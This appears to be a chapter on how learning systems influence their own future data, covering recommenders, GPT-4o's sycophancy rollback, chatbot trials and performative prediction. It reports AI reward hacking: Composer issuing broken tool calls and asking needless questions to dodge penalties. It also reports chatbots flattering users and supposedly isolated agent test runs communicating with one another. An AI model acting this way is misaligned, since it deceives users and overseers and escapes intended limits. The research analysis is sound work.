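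Ordinary training nearly always passed both tests, but *population-based training* often failed them. This method trains many learners side by side. At intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. In the second test, a learner that has been cooperating scores 0 in a given round and one that has been defecting scores −½, so the method tends to copy the cooperator even when it compares scores for a single round. Failures were more common with large populations and short intervals between replacements.

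A learner can also fail without any such competition. Q-learning keeps a running average of the reward that follows each action and usually chooses the action with the higher average. Defecting looks good when it follows cooperation, but once the learner switches to defecting, most of its defections follow other defections and earn −½. This lowers the average for defecting until the learner goes back to cooperating. In the paper's main illustration, three of five runs cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. The appendix reports a more modest 10 failures in 30 runs, all of which began with a cooperative previous choice and an artificial memory of one bad defection. The failure is real, but without that special start, Q-learning always learned to defect.

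Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article a reader will click on and uses that to choose the top article. If the reader's type is interested in that article, readers of that type become more likely to visit, which violates independent start. Seeing the article also slightly increases their interest in the topic, which violates stable response.

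Some shift was therefore certain, and the question was whether the training method would increase it. With population-based training, the site's predictions became accurate sooner, its audience changed faster, and readers' interests changed both faster and more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of reader. For learners with the same accuracy, population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training when accuracy was above about 60% and less when it was below, which suggests that only fairly capable learners can exploit their influence. The results held across different settings only when the types of reader began in roughly equal numbers and the audience changed faster than readers' interests.

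One possible remedy is *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a learner cooperates, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit, so training is less likely to favor the cooperator. This almost eliminated failures in the unit tests, although small populations with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It had no noticeable effect on the shift in the news simulation. Krueger and colleagues think the copies became too different, so that a learner adapted to one audience did badly with the next. Context swapping also assumes that the copies don't affect each other, so a company that tried it with groups of real users would already need the independence it was trying to achieve.

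Scoring each interaction separately therefore doesn't guarantee that a learner will ignore the links between interactions, because the whole process that selects the learner matters. A company that tries several recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the best figures is doing something close to population-based training by hand. If one version did well because it drove difficult users away, the company would keep it without anyone intending that result.

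### Whether learning can look past the episode

In 2019, contributors to the AI Alignment Forum discussed which learning algorithms have this problem. The discussion began with Wei Dai's (2019) post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, about question-answering systems that learn from one episode at a time. A commenter, Ofer, proposed a deliberately crude algorithm that replaces all of a system's settings with random ones when it fails an episode and keeps them when it succeeds. Over a long enough time, this should favour systems that make themselves succeed in every future episode.

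Suppose random settings produce two kinds of system equally often. One succeeds in 90% of episodes. The other succeeds in 80% of first episodes, but makes later users so predictable that it then succeeds in 99% of episodes. The first lasts ten episodes on average, and the second lasts 81. The algorithm would spend almost 90% of its time using the system that manipulates its users, even though it bases each decision about what to keep on only one episode.

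Wei Dai replied that gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, adjusts the settings in whatever direction would have improved the current episode, so it should move away from behaviour that sacrifices this episode for later ones. Ofer agreed and withdrew the argument as applied to gradient descent, but thought it still applied to evolutionary algorithms. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, said he wouldn't call Ofer's algorithm episodic at all, because it optimises total performance. He added that most commonly used algorithms are known to optimise reward within each episode, at least roughly, but that he knew of no mechanical test for this.

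That answer is reassuring about ordinary gradient descent, and the results of Krueger and colleagues broadly support it, but it doesn't settle what happens inside a more capable system. Another commenter, evhub, argued that a trained system might care about later episodes because that is a more natural goal than caring about only one. The danger would be greater where the boundary between episodes is messy, as it is in the real world. Wei Dai doubted this, since training should gradually remove any farsightedness that hurt performance in the current episode. Neither offered an experiment to settle the disagreement.

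A learner can affect later episodes even if it isn't optimized for them. A recommender optimized only for the next click may repeatedly show someone football because she clicked on it once, and she may become a football fan even though the recommender has no incentive to change her taste.

### Estimating changes in taste before deployment

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating how a recommender would change users' tastes before a company releases it. They train a model on records of what earlier recommenders offered and what people chose. The model estimates each person's current tastes and predicts their next choice. It can then simulate how those tastes would develop with a recommender that nobody has used yet.

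The company also has to judge which changes are acceptable. People's tastes change anyway, and a recommender that prevented this would do harm too. Carroll and colleagues use two rough standards, the tastes a user had at the beginning and those she would develop if the recommendations were random. They calculate how much she would have enjoyed the items she chose with the new recommender, judged by each of these sets of tastes. A low score means the recommender may have changed her tastes to suit what it offers.

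They tested the method on simulated users, whose true tastes they knew. In two regions of the range of possible tastes, users chose more predictably, which gave a recommender a reason to move people there. One recommender maximised immediate engagement. Another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a longer series of recommendations, and a third did the same but also earned reward for satisfying the two alternative sets of tastes. The scores were:

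| Recommender | Users' actual tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with safeguards | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender did best by the usual measure, but the choices it led users to make would on average have had no value to them, judged by their original tastes. The first also shifted users' tastes, though less strongly. The safeguards largely prevented these shifts but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the reduction slight, though a company that depends on advertising revenue might consider it large.

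As with the toothbrushing app, treating the whole user as one episode keeps changes in her taste within that episode, so they need not break the independence between users. But if the return is total engagement, the learner can increase it by changing her taste to one that is easier to satisfy. The return doesn't account for whether she would have wanted that change, so the complete-loss condition fails.

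The method's accuracy with real people is unknown. When Carroll and colleagues replaced the true tastes with their model's estimates, the recommenders kept the same ranking, but the estimated score of the long-term recommender without safeguards, combined over the three measures, was 8.91 when its true score was 6.33. A safety check that errs in this direction could approve a harmful recommender. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and in 2022 they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much of it happens in practice.

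### Evidence from real platforms

Recent field experiments show that recommendations strongly affect how much people use a platform. The evidence that they change what people like or believe is weaker and more mixed.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment that switched off personalised recommendations for some users of a social media platform. Over one month, they spent 35% less time there than other users, a reduction of about 2.5 hours. Yet the two groups' attitudes hardly differed in a survey of more than 8,000 people, which was large enough to rule out effects as small as 5 percentage points. Users without personalisation saw fewer toxic posts but shared a larger proportion of those they saw, so a month with a different feed doesn't seem to have removed their taste for such posts.

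This null result is informative, but it doesn't show that recommendations have no effect on attitudes. The experiment could have missed an effect of 2 points, which would be two million people on a platform with 100 million users. It also removed personalisation from people who had already been using it. If personalisation had already changed their attitudes, a month without it might not have reversed the change.

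An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, found evidence of such an asymmetry. Germain Gauthier and colleagues, reporting in *Nature* in 2026, assigned American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved some political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching the other way had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. Neither switch measurably affected which party people identified with, but the effects of the recommendations still carried over to later visits through the accounts people followed.

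An apparent change in users' tastes can also be a discovery of tastes they already had. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign against late-night viewing on a short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform made selected users more likely to see clips of celebrities encouraging them to rest. During the campaign week, these users' late-night viewing rose by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18%. Their use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

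Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos. It seldom showed those videos, so it received little evidence that it was wrong. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the recommender kept showing more celebrity videos afterward. On this account, the later increase came from what the recommender had learned, not from a change in people's tastes, so it wouldn't count as carry-over.

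Random assignment alone can't confirm that explanation, because people who spent a week watching more videos at 3 a.m. may also have formed a habit. To support their explanation, Luo and colleagues cite changes in the content of users' feeds and differences between people who had previously seen more or less celebrity content. A more direct test would give both groups the same feed after the campaign and check whether their viewing still differed. Under either explanation, the engagement figures don't measure how much sleep users lost.

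Feeds can change quickly. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) set up test accounts on TikTok, searched for a topic and watched the first 25 videos. For all three topics tried, the next 200 recommendations soon filled with that topic. Test accounts have no tastes, so this is evidence only about the recommender. But it means a person's viewing history can narrow quickly while her tastes stay the same, so clicks alone are poor evidence that her tastes have changed.

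These experiments are even less informative about arrivals because they compare only people who already use a platform. They can't count those who never joined because of what it had shown to others. The 35% drop in viewing time shows that recommendations affect how long existing users stay, but it can't be used to estimate α, which measures the tastes of the next users. To estimate α, a company could launch different recommenders in similar cities and compare who joins in each.

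## Conversations used to retrain chatbots and coding assistants

A chatbot conversation looks a lot like an episode as theorists define it. It has an end, and it seems to have a fresh start because every new chat opens blank, whereas nothing on a video site marks where a viewer's history ends and a new one begins. Some companies also retrain their models on what users do in these chats.

### What a new chat clears

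A chatbot computes each reply from its *weights*, the billions of numbers set by training, and from the text in view. That text is the conversation so far and usually a *system prompt* containing the company's standing instructions. Opening a new chat clears the conversation. If nothing else carried over between chats except the weights and the system prompt, earlier chats could not affect the reply to a given first message until the company changed the weights or the prompt.

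Several other things do last:

| What lasts | Example | Conditions at risk |
|---|---|---|
| The user | She acts on yesterday's advice, or stops using the chatbot | Independent start, stable response, continuation |
| Stored memory | Notes from earlier chats appear in the new one | Independent start |
| Files and accounts | An assistant has edited a program or sent an email | Independent start |
| The model | The company retrains it on ratings from earlier chats | None by itself |

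Like the toothbrushing app's weekly updates, retraining isn't carry-over by itself. But those updates reached at most 79 people, while a bad update to a popular chatbot affects millions of conversations before anyone can learn from the first few.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with users or praising them whether or not they are right. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

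According to the same post, OpenAI begins training such updates by having the model imitate a broad set of ideal responses. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals reflect qualities such as whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

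OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, including some to memory, had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 40% of the total reward, the frank answer has the higher total, 0.72 to 0.66. A change that raises the ratings' share to 48% passes when tested alone, because the frank answer still scores higher. Two such changes raise the share to 56%, which gives the flattering answer the higher total, 0.72 to 0.69.

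Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to some users and compares their behaviour with that of other users. The small group that tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the favourable user data, a decision it later called wrong.

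The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that there were problems with the model's behavior, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its shorter account, OpenAI admits that it had relied too heavily on users' immediate reactions and had not properly considered how their interactions with the chatbot change over time. It also says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

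A thumbs-up records what a user thinks of a reply when she reads it. Suppose a woman asks on Friday whether to quit her job, likes the chatbot's encouragement and gives it a thumbs-up. If she resigns and regrets it on Monday, the rating stays positive. The complete loss condition fails because the reward for Friday's reply doesn't include Monday's regret. Restoring the old model protects the next person who asks, but it doesn't undo her resignation. OpenAI's two posts are evidence that the reward favoured flattery, but neither measures how much harm of this kind followed.

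OpenAI's A/B test resembled sentinel dosing in a drug trial, because a few people tried the new version before everyone else. It failed as a safeguard because the company's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and a flattering model can do well on all of these.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction and would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. A longer-term measure might detect Monday's regret. But people who grow used to flattery may come to rate frank answers lower, and long-term satisfaction would then favour flattering models too. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues' simulated recommender raised long-term engagement by changing what users liked.

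### Chatbot users over several weeks

A month before the update, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had released a trial of ChatGPT's effects on its users. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

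*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, the companion paper by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), reports that 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the trial. The revised version of the trial's own paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on the four outcomes. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot did worse on all four, whichever group they were in.

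The first version of the paper reported that voice users ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, after adjusting for time spent. That adjustment can mislead because the assigned format affected how long people talked. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day and engaging-voice users 6.2. At six minutes a day, the adjusted comparison therefore matches an unusually keen text user with an ordinary voice user.

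The link with heavy use is also hard to interpret, because long chats may make people lonelier or growing loneliness may lead people to chat for longer. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how a month without one would have affected them. The researchers also didn't measure dependence and problematic use until a week in, when some of the effect might already have occurred.

Averages can hide a small group of people who react strongly. Phang and colleagues also ran automated checks for emotional content on the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most users showed little of it, but a small number showed it in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, most users' behaviour hardly changed, and the few who changed moved in both directions. The researchers couldn't tell from the records whether the chatbot or events in these users'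 lives had caused the changes.

A later British trial varied the chatbot's behaviour more strongly. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted the internal computations of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, to produce five versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. The trial assigned 2,028 adults to these versions for four weeks, with a five- to ten-minute conversation every weekday.

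In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. People's responses to the same version therefore changed with repeated use, and first-session ratings overstated how much they would later like it. A company that waited a month before comparing the versions would still have preferred the warm ones.

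Participants grew more attached to the chatbot as they came to like it less. Those who talked to a warm version reported more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger wish for AI companionship, both by about 6 points. In 23% of participants, liking fell over the month while sadness when conversations ended rose. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one. Warmth had no discernible effect on emotional or social health.

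A parallel trial by the same team gives some support to treating each conversation as an independent episode. In it, 1,506 people had only one conversation with a chatbot and answered questions a month later. Whether the chatbot had been warm or cold made no detectable difference to their wish for AI companionship, so a single ordinary chat may have very little lasting effect. But most people who use chatbots have many chats, and, as with the antibiotic prescriptions, effects too small to detect one at a time can add up.

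*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing whether clearing the chat history gives a fresh start. The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. The researchers cleared the chat history after each conversation, so the chatbot retained nothing.

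Users felt better understood by the sycophantic chatbot as the weeks passed. Compared with the neutral group, they also became more inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot relative to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Their satisfaction with their social lives was slightly lower, at 5.51 against 5.70. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, so these effects must have carried over through the users themselves.

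Several feared effects did not appear. People with the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others as the neutral group did and scored about the same on intellectual humility. In another experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more. The drop in social satisfaction was an exploratory result, so it is less certain than the study's main findings.

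Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three versions briefly and choose one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic version. A company that relied on short comparisons would have picked it too, much as OpenAI's A/B test favoured the GPT-4o update.

Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It reports that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, through less contact with people. The study was not an experiment, and its statistical correction for the 63% who didn't return depends on assumptions about why they left. About a quarter of those who returned had stopped using chatbots altogether, but the survey's design can't show whether earlier conversations led them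 to stop.

None of these trials could reliably detect rare but severe harm. If one user in 10,000 had a dangerous reaction, a trial of 2,000 people would most likely contain no such case. The same rate would mean 50,000 people among the 500 million who used ChatGPT weekly at the time of the GPT-4o update.

If each user is treated as one episode, that episode includes her attachment to the chatbot and her changed expectations, just as it included habituation to toothbrushing prompts. But chatbot use has no 70-day limit, so H could cover thousands of replies over many years. The episode also leaves out effects on her friends. If she finds them less satisfying to talk to and sees them less often, ratings of the chatbot don't record their loss.

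### When the chatbot remembers

When a chatbot has stored memory, earlier chats affect it as well as the user. A memory system typically saves selected facts from a conversation as notes and adds the relevant ones to the text of later chats.

Suppose that on Monday a user says she thinks antibiotics would cure her cold, and the chatbot explains that colds are viral. The system might save only a note that she believes antibiotics cure colds. On Friday she asks what works best for a cold, without saying what she believes. A model that reads the note may lean towards the answer she seems to want.

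Two recent sets of tests found this kind of effect. *PersistBench* (2026) gave models stored notes with false beliefs or extreme opinions, then asked questions that called for an objective answer. Models echoed the notes even though the user put no pressure on them in the question. Some notes described the user as an expert, and the models deferred to that supposed expertise.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems and five models, and found more sycophancy with the memory systems than when models simply read the earlier chats. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts the notes. A plausible reason is that a short note can keep someone's opinion but lose the correction that came after it, as in the example of the cold.

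These tests cover only part of how one conversation could harm the next. Carry-over requires that something the chatbot did on Monday changes what happens on Friday. The user already believed in antibiotics before Monday's chat, so the note might have been the same whatever the chatbot replied. The chatbot's reply would affect Friday's answer if flattery had strengthened her belief, or if the system had noted that the chatbot agreed with her. *PersistBench* measures how notes change answers, but it supplies the notes ready-made, so it does not test whether earlier answers affect them.

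Kirk and colleagues randomized whether the chatbot in their trial could see a person's previous chats. People noticed the difference, rating its memory 84 out of 100 with access and 33 without. Yet access had no effect on how engaging or helpful they found the chatbot, or on their emotional or social health, though it led them to see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend. OpenAI likewise said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases after the GPT-4o update, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase.

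The findings are compatible because the benchmarks used notes chosen to induce errors, while the trial used ordinary conversations and asked people how they felt. Memory seems able to distort particular answers without changing the average user's experience much. Switching memory off removes the notes but would not make conversations independent, because the users in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial changed without it.

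### A new Composer every five hours

The company Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and one of the models behind it is Composer. In 2026 Cursor was retraining Composer on live use far more often than the few major updates OpenAI had made to GPT-4o in a year. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

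1. Users work with the current *checkpoint*, a saved version of the model.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from these interactions and turns users' reactions into rewards.
3. It calculates how to change the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. It tests the new checkpoint for signs that it has become worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint to users, and the cycle starts again.

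Speed matters because the data should come from the version of the model that the company is training. Users' reactions to an older version may reward or punish behavior that the current one no longer shows. Even with fresh data, the rewards are noisy and the method needs large batches to make progress.

Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor used A/B tests to compare versions of Composer 1.5. Composer's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest but could matter to a company with many users. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of people tested, the margins of error or how long an edit had to remain in the code to count.

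Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. The first involved *tool calls*, the commands a model issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never brought a negative reward.

Suppose an attempt at a hard task succeeds 20% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. Its expected reward is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so training makes such attempts less likely. A broken call gets no score, so it isn't penalized. As real attempts become rarer, broken calls make up a larger share of the model's behavior on hard tasks, even if training never rewards them directly. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

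Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. This was harder to spot than the other trick because clarifying questions are often sensible. But part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it always had an incentive to ask another question. Uncorrected, this would have led to far fewer edits, but Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward.

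In both cases, the user waited for help and got a failed command or an unnecessary question, and the reward did not count this immediate loss. Regret covers every episode, but Cursor's training data at first left out the episodes in which a tool call had failed.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks harder to sustain than simulated training does. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, while real users want their work done and react when it isn't. The two cases give this argument some support, since the company found and fixed both. The argument is strongest for faults that users notice quickly.

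### Costs that appear after the first hour

Composer usually receives a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, but some software faults take months to appear. Jackson and colleagues don't measure effects on a codebase or on users' trust over months, so the harms described here are inferred.

Suppose an edit saves a developer ten minutes today but duplicates code that should have stayed in one place, so every later change to that part of the program takes a minute longer. After fifty changes, the team has lost a net 40 minutes. The edit would still count as a success on both of Cursor's quality measures, because the developer accepted it and it stayed in the code.

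Episodic regret would not count the loss either, because even the best policy has to start with the copied code when a colleague opens the same program a month later. The colleague's conversation does not start independently of earlier ones, just as later patients who arrive with resistant bacteria do not start independently of earlier patients.

Recording whether edits last is better than relying on thumbs ratings, because a developer who discovers a bad edit will often remove it. But code can also last because nobody has looked at it or because other code depends on it, so a security flaw could remain for years.

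If a fault takes 30 days to emerge and Cursor releases a checkpoint every five hours, 144 checkpoints will have followed the one that caused it. The company could still trace the fault if it kept good records, but by then the same fault might have affected many other programs. Fast updates are an advantage when feedback is also fast, but when harms appear slowly, they have the same weakness as dosing six volunteers in one morning, because many can be exposed before the first harm is noticed.

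A shared codebase also complicates A/B tests. If one member of a team has the new version of Composer and another has the old one, both work on code that both versions have edited. If the new version produces code that is harder to maintain, both developers will struggle with it, and the comparison will understate the harm, as the antibiotic comparison did when resistance lowered the results of both drugs equally. Assigning whole teams to one version would avoid most of this problem, provided that the teams don't share code.

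Users' trust in the assistant could also change their later responses. A developer who has found a serious mistake may check every edit or give the assistant only easy tasks. The next checkpoint would then learn from an easier mix of tasks and more suspicious reactions, both partly caused by earlier checkpoints. After a run of good edits, she might instead trust the assistant too much and stop checking, which would raise the share of edits she keeps without making them better.

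Jackson and colleagues expect assistants to work for hours before returning to the user, who will then judge a complete result instead of a single edit. This should make the reward a better measure of whether the task succeeded. It would still not measure the work of maintaining the result, which begins after the user has accepted it.

### Learning from a user's history

Some methods use much more of a user's past conversations. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, train a model on records from WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. Their program summarises each user's earlier conversations as a *persona*, a short description of what she tends to prefer. If she often asks for figures, the persona includes that preference.

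One of their methods generates 64 candidate replies to a request. A second model scores how well each reply suits the request and the persona, and training moves the chatbot towards the best-scoring reply and away from the worst. Another method looks for messages in which a user asks for something better, and has the model rewrite its earlier reply accordingly. Such messages made up 26.5% of all user messages, while 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. Both methods beat the alternatives tested at personalisation and following instructions.

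Composer is trained on reactions within the hour, whereas this approach uses a history that may cover many past conversations. But the score still applies to one reply and does not measure how that reply will affect the user next month. If earlier flattery has led a user to expect agreement, her persona could list agreement as a preference, and training would then make the model agree with her more. Jin and colleagues did not test for this.

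Their records couldn't have shown it in any case, because the training took place offline, on past conversations. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, the team also kept only the users' messages and had a Llama model write new replies to fit them. The user's next message therefore stays the same whatever the new reply says. This is convenient for training, but it removes the reply's effect on the user.

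Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, make a similar simplification with conversations from deployed shopping assistants. They turn every exchange into "an independent training instance". Each instance still includes the conversation so far and, because the past matters, a profile of the user with her recent preferences and a memory of her shopping. "Independent" therefore describes how they divide the data and doesn't establish that one recommendation leaves the next exchange unaffected.

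Their method has two stages, and both leave out some customers who left without buying. The first trains the model only on conversations that ended in a purchase, and rewards it for ranking the purchased item highly. The second also uses complaints and corrections from unsuccessful conversations, but discards exchanges in which the shopper changed the subject or gave up. Zhang and colleagues discard these because they reveal little about the quality of a recommendation. This is a reasonable way to reduce noise, but a shopper who gives up in frustration may never return, a loss that continuation is supposed to rule out. Discarding failed tool calls caused problems for Composer, and discarding these exchanges could cause problems here if poor recommendations led shoppers to leave.

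### Training runs that start from a copy

Most of a coding model's practice can take place without live users. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a later model that Cursor trained by reinforcement learning on simulated coding sessions. Each attempt begins with a codebase in an isolated *container*, a sealed-off space where the model can edit files and run programs. Several attempts start from the same problem, and a mistake in one doesn't damage the files used by another. Starting a new attempt therefore resets the environment, which makes it much more like starting a new chess game than admitting a new patient to a hospital.

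Simulated training can also catch some untidy habits before they reach users' code. During training, the model began to leave long passages of its reasoning in code comments, and Cursor adds further rewards to discourage such behaviour when it sees it. A developer with a deadline might have accepted the code because it worked.

Jackson and colleagues point out that simulations are limited because a computer is much easier to imitate than the person using it. Cursor trains on live use because it wants to learn from real people's reactions. But those people remember earlier sessions and keep the edited code, so Cursor cannot restore the starting conditions before each session, as it could in a simulation.

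Even simulated runs are independent only if the isolation between them works. In August 2026, OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that test runs of OpenAI's agents had communicated with one another and affected an outside company in July, although the runs were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI later paused some of its training, so what happens in one group of runs can also determine whether later runs take place.

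## Chatbot text that returns through speech, the web and training data

Simulated training runs can be isolated from one another, but people who use the same chatbot share a language and the web. Suppose a student asks a chatbot to polish an essay, picks up a word it uses often, and publishes the essay online, where it becomes training data for a later model. The conversation does her no harm and changes almost nothing for anyone else. But if hundreds of millions of people do the same, later conversations may start with users who talk and think differently, and with a model trained partly on chatbot text.

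*Technohybridism* (2026) separates two parts of this process. In the technical part, models train on the output of earlier models. In the social part, people and institutions select which machine-written text to keep and repeat. This selection can have consequences without any retraining, so a model could keep changing its users even after the company froze it.

### Models that change the data they predict

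A prediction can influence the outcome it predicts. If a bank expects a borrower to default and charges her more interest, she becomes more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions *performative*. A company that retrains such a model on recent data is using data the previous model helped produce, which is a case of auto-induced distributional shift.

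D(θ) denotes the data that arise when model θ is in use. The *performative risk* of θ is its average error on D(θ). A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest error of all models on the data that it produces, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk of all models, with each model measured on the data that it would itself produce.

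Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. The same arithmetic applies to a keyboard app that predicts whether people will write "purchase" or "buy". Suppose people would choose "purchase" 70% of the time without the app, and each percentage point by which the app's prediction exceeds 50% raises the actual rate by a fifth of a point.

| Model | Predicted rate | Actual rate | Average squared error |
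|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

Retraining moves the prediction from 70% to 74%, then to 74.8%, and it settles at 75%. The optimal model's prediction is almost 7 points too high, but it lowers the overall error by pushing people towards a more predictable choice. In a review also titled *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call these two ways of reducing error "learning" and "steering". "Optimal" here refers only to the app's error, and the calculation doesn't account for whether people wanted to write "purchase" more often.

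A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data respond mildly enough to changes in the model, and they bound how far the result can be from the optimum, but that bound can be loose. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable models converge to the model with the highest performative risk.

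In this first version of the theory, the data depend only on the current model, so withdrawing a model would undo its influence at once. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the data depend on the population's previous state as well. In one of its examples, a fixed fraction of the population's behaviour adjusts to the current model in each round. If that fraction is a tenth, a new model has had 10% of its eventual effect after one round and about 65% after ten. A short test would miss most of the change, and most of the accumulated effect would remain one round after the model was withdrawn.

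Lasting effects can also stop retraining from settling. Suppose the outcome is 1 plus 0.6 times the prediction, and each new model predicts the latest outcome. The predictions settle at 2.5. If 0.6 times the previous outcome is also added each time, they grow without limit. Language seems closer to the second case, because someone who has learned a phrase can keep using it after the company changes the model.

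### Chatbot words in speech and on the web

A word that chatbots often use may appear in an essay only because the writer pasted in a chatbot's text. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues therefore studied unscripted speech in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024). They have since extended the analysis to April 2026, and it now covers 824,634 podcast episodes. To identify words that ChatGPT tends to use, they had GPT models edit human texts and recorded which words became more common. For each word, they then built a *synthetic control*, a blend of other words whose combined frequency had followed the same course before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The blend's frequency after the release is an estimate of how common the word would have been without ChatGPT.

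Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcasts than its control predicted (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, though the education figure narrowly missed statistical significance, and sport podcasts showed no increase. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so.

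The podcasts alone can't rule out every other cause, but the timing is fairly specific. When Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with earlier, false release dates for ChatGPT, the favoured words showed no such rise. They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used a word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it and 23% if it had used the synonym. Only 15 participants had noticed a pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment shows that the chatbot's word choice affected theirs, although only over a few minutes.

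An earlier study, *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), found that words typical of chatbots were becoming more common in machine-learning papers and talks. The study shows only when these words became more common, and speakers may have read some of the talks from chatbot-edited notes.

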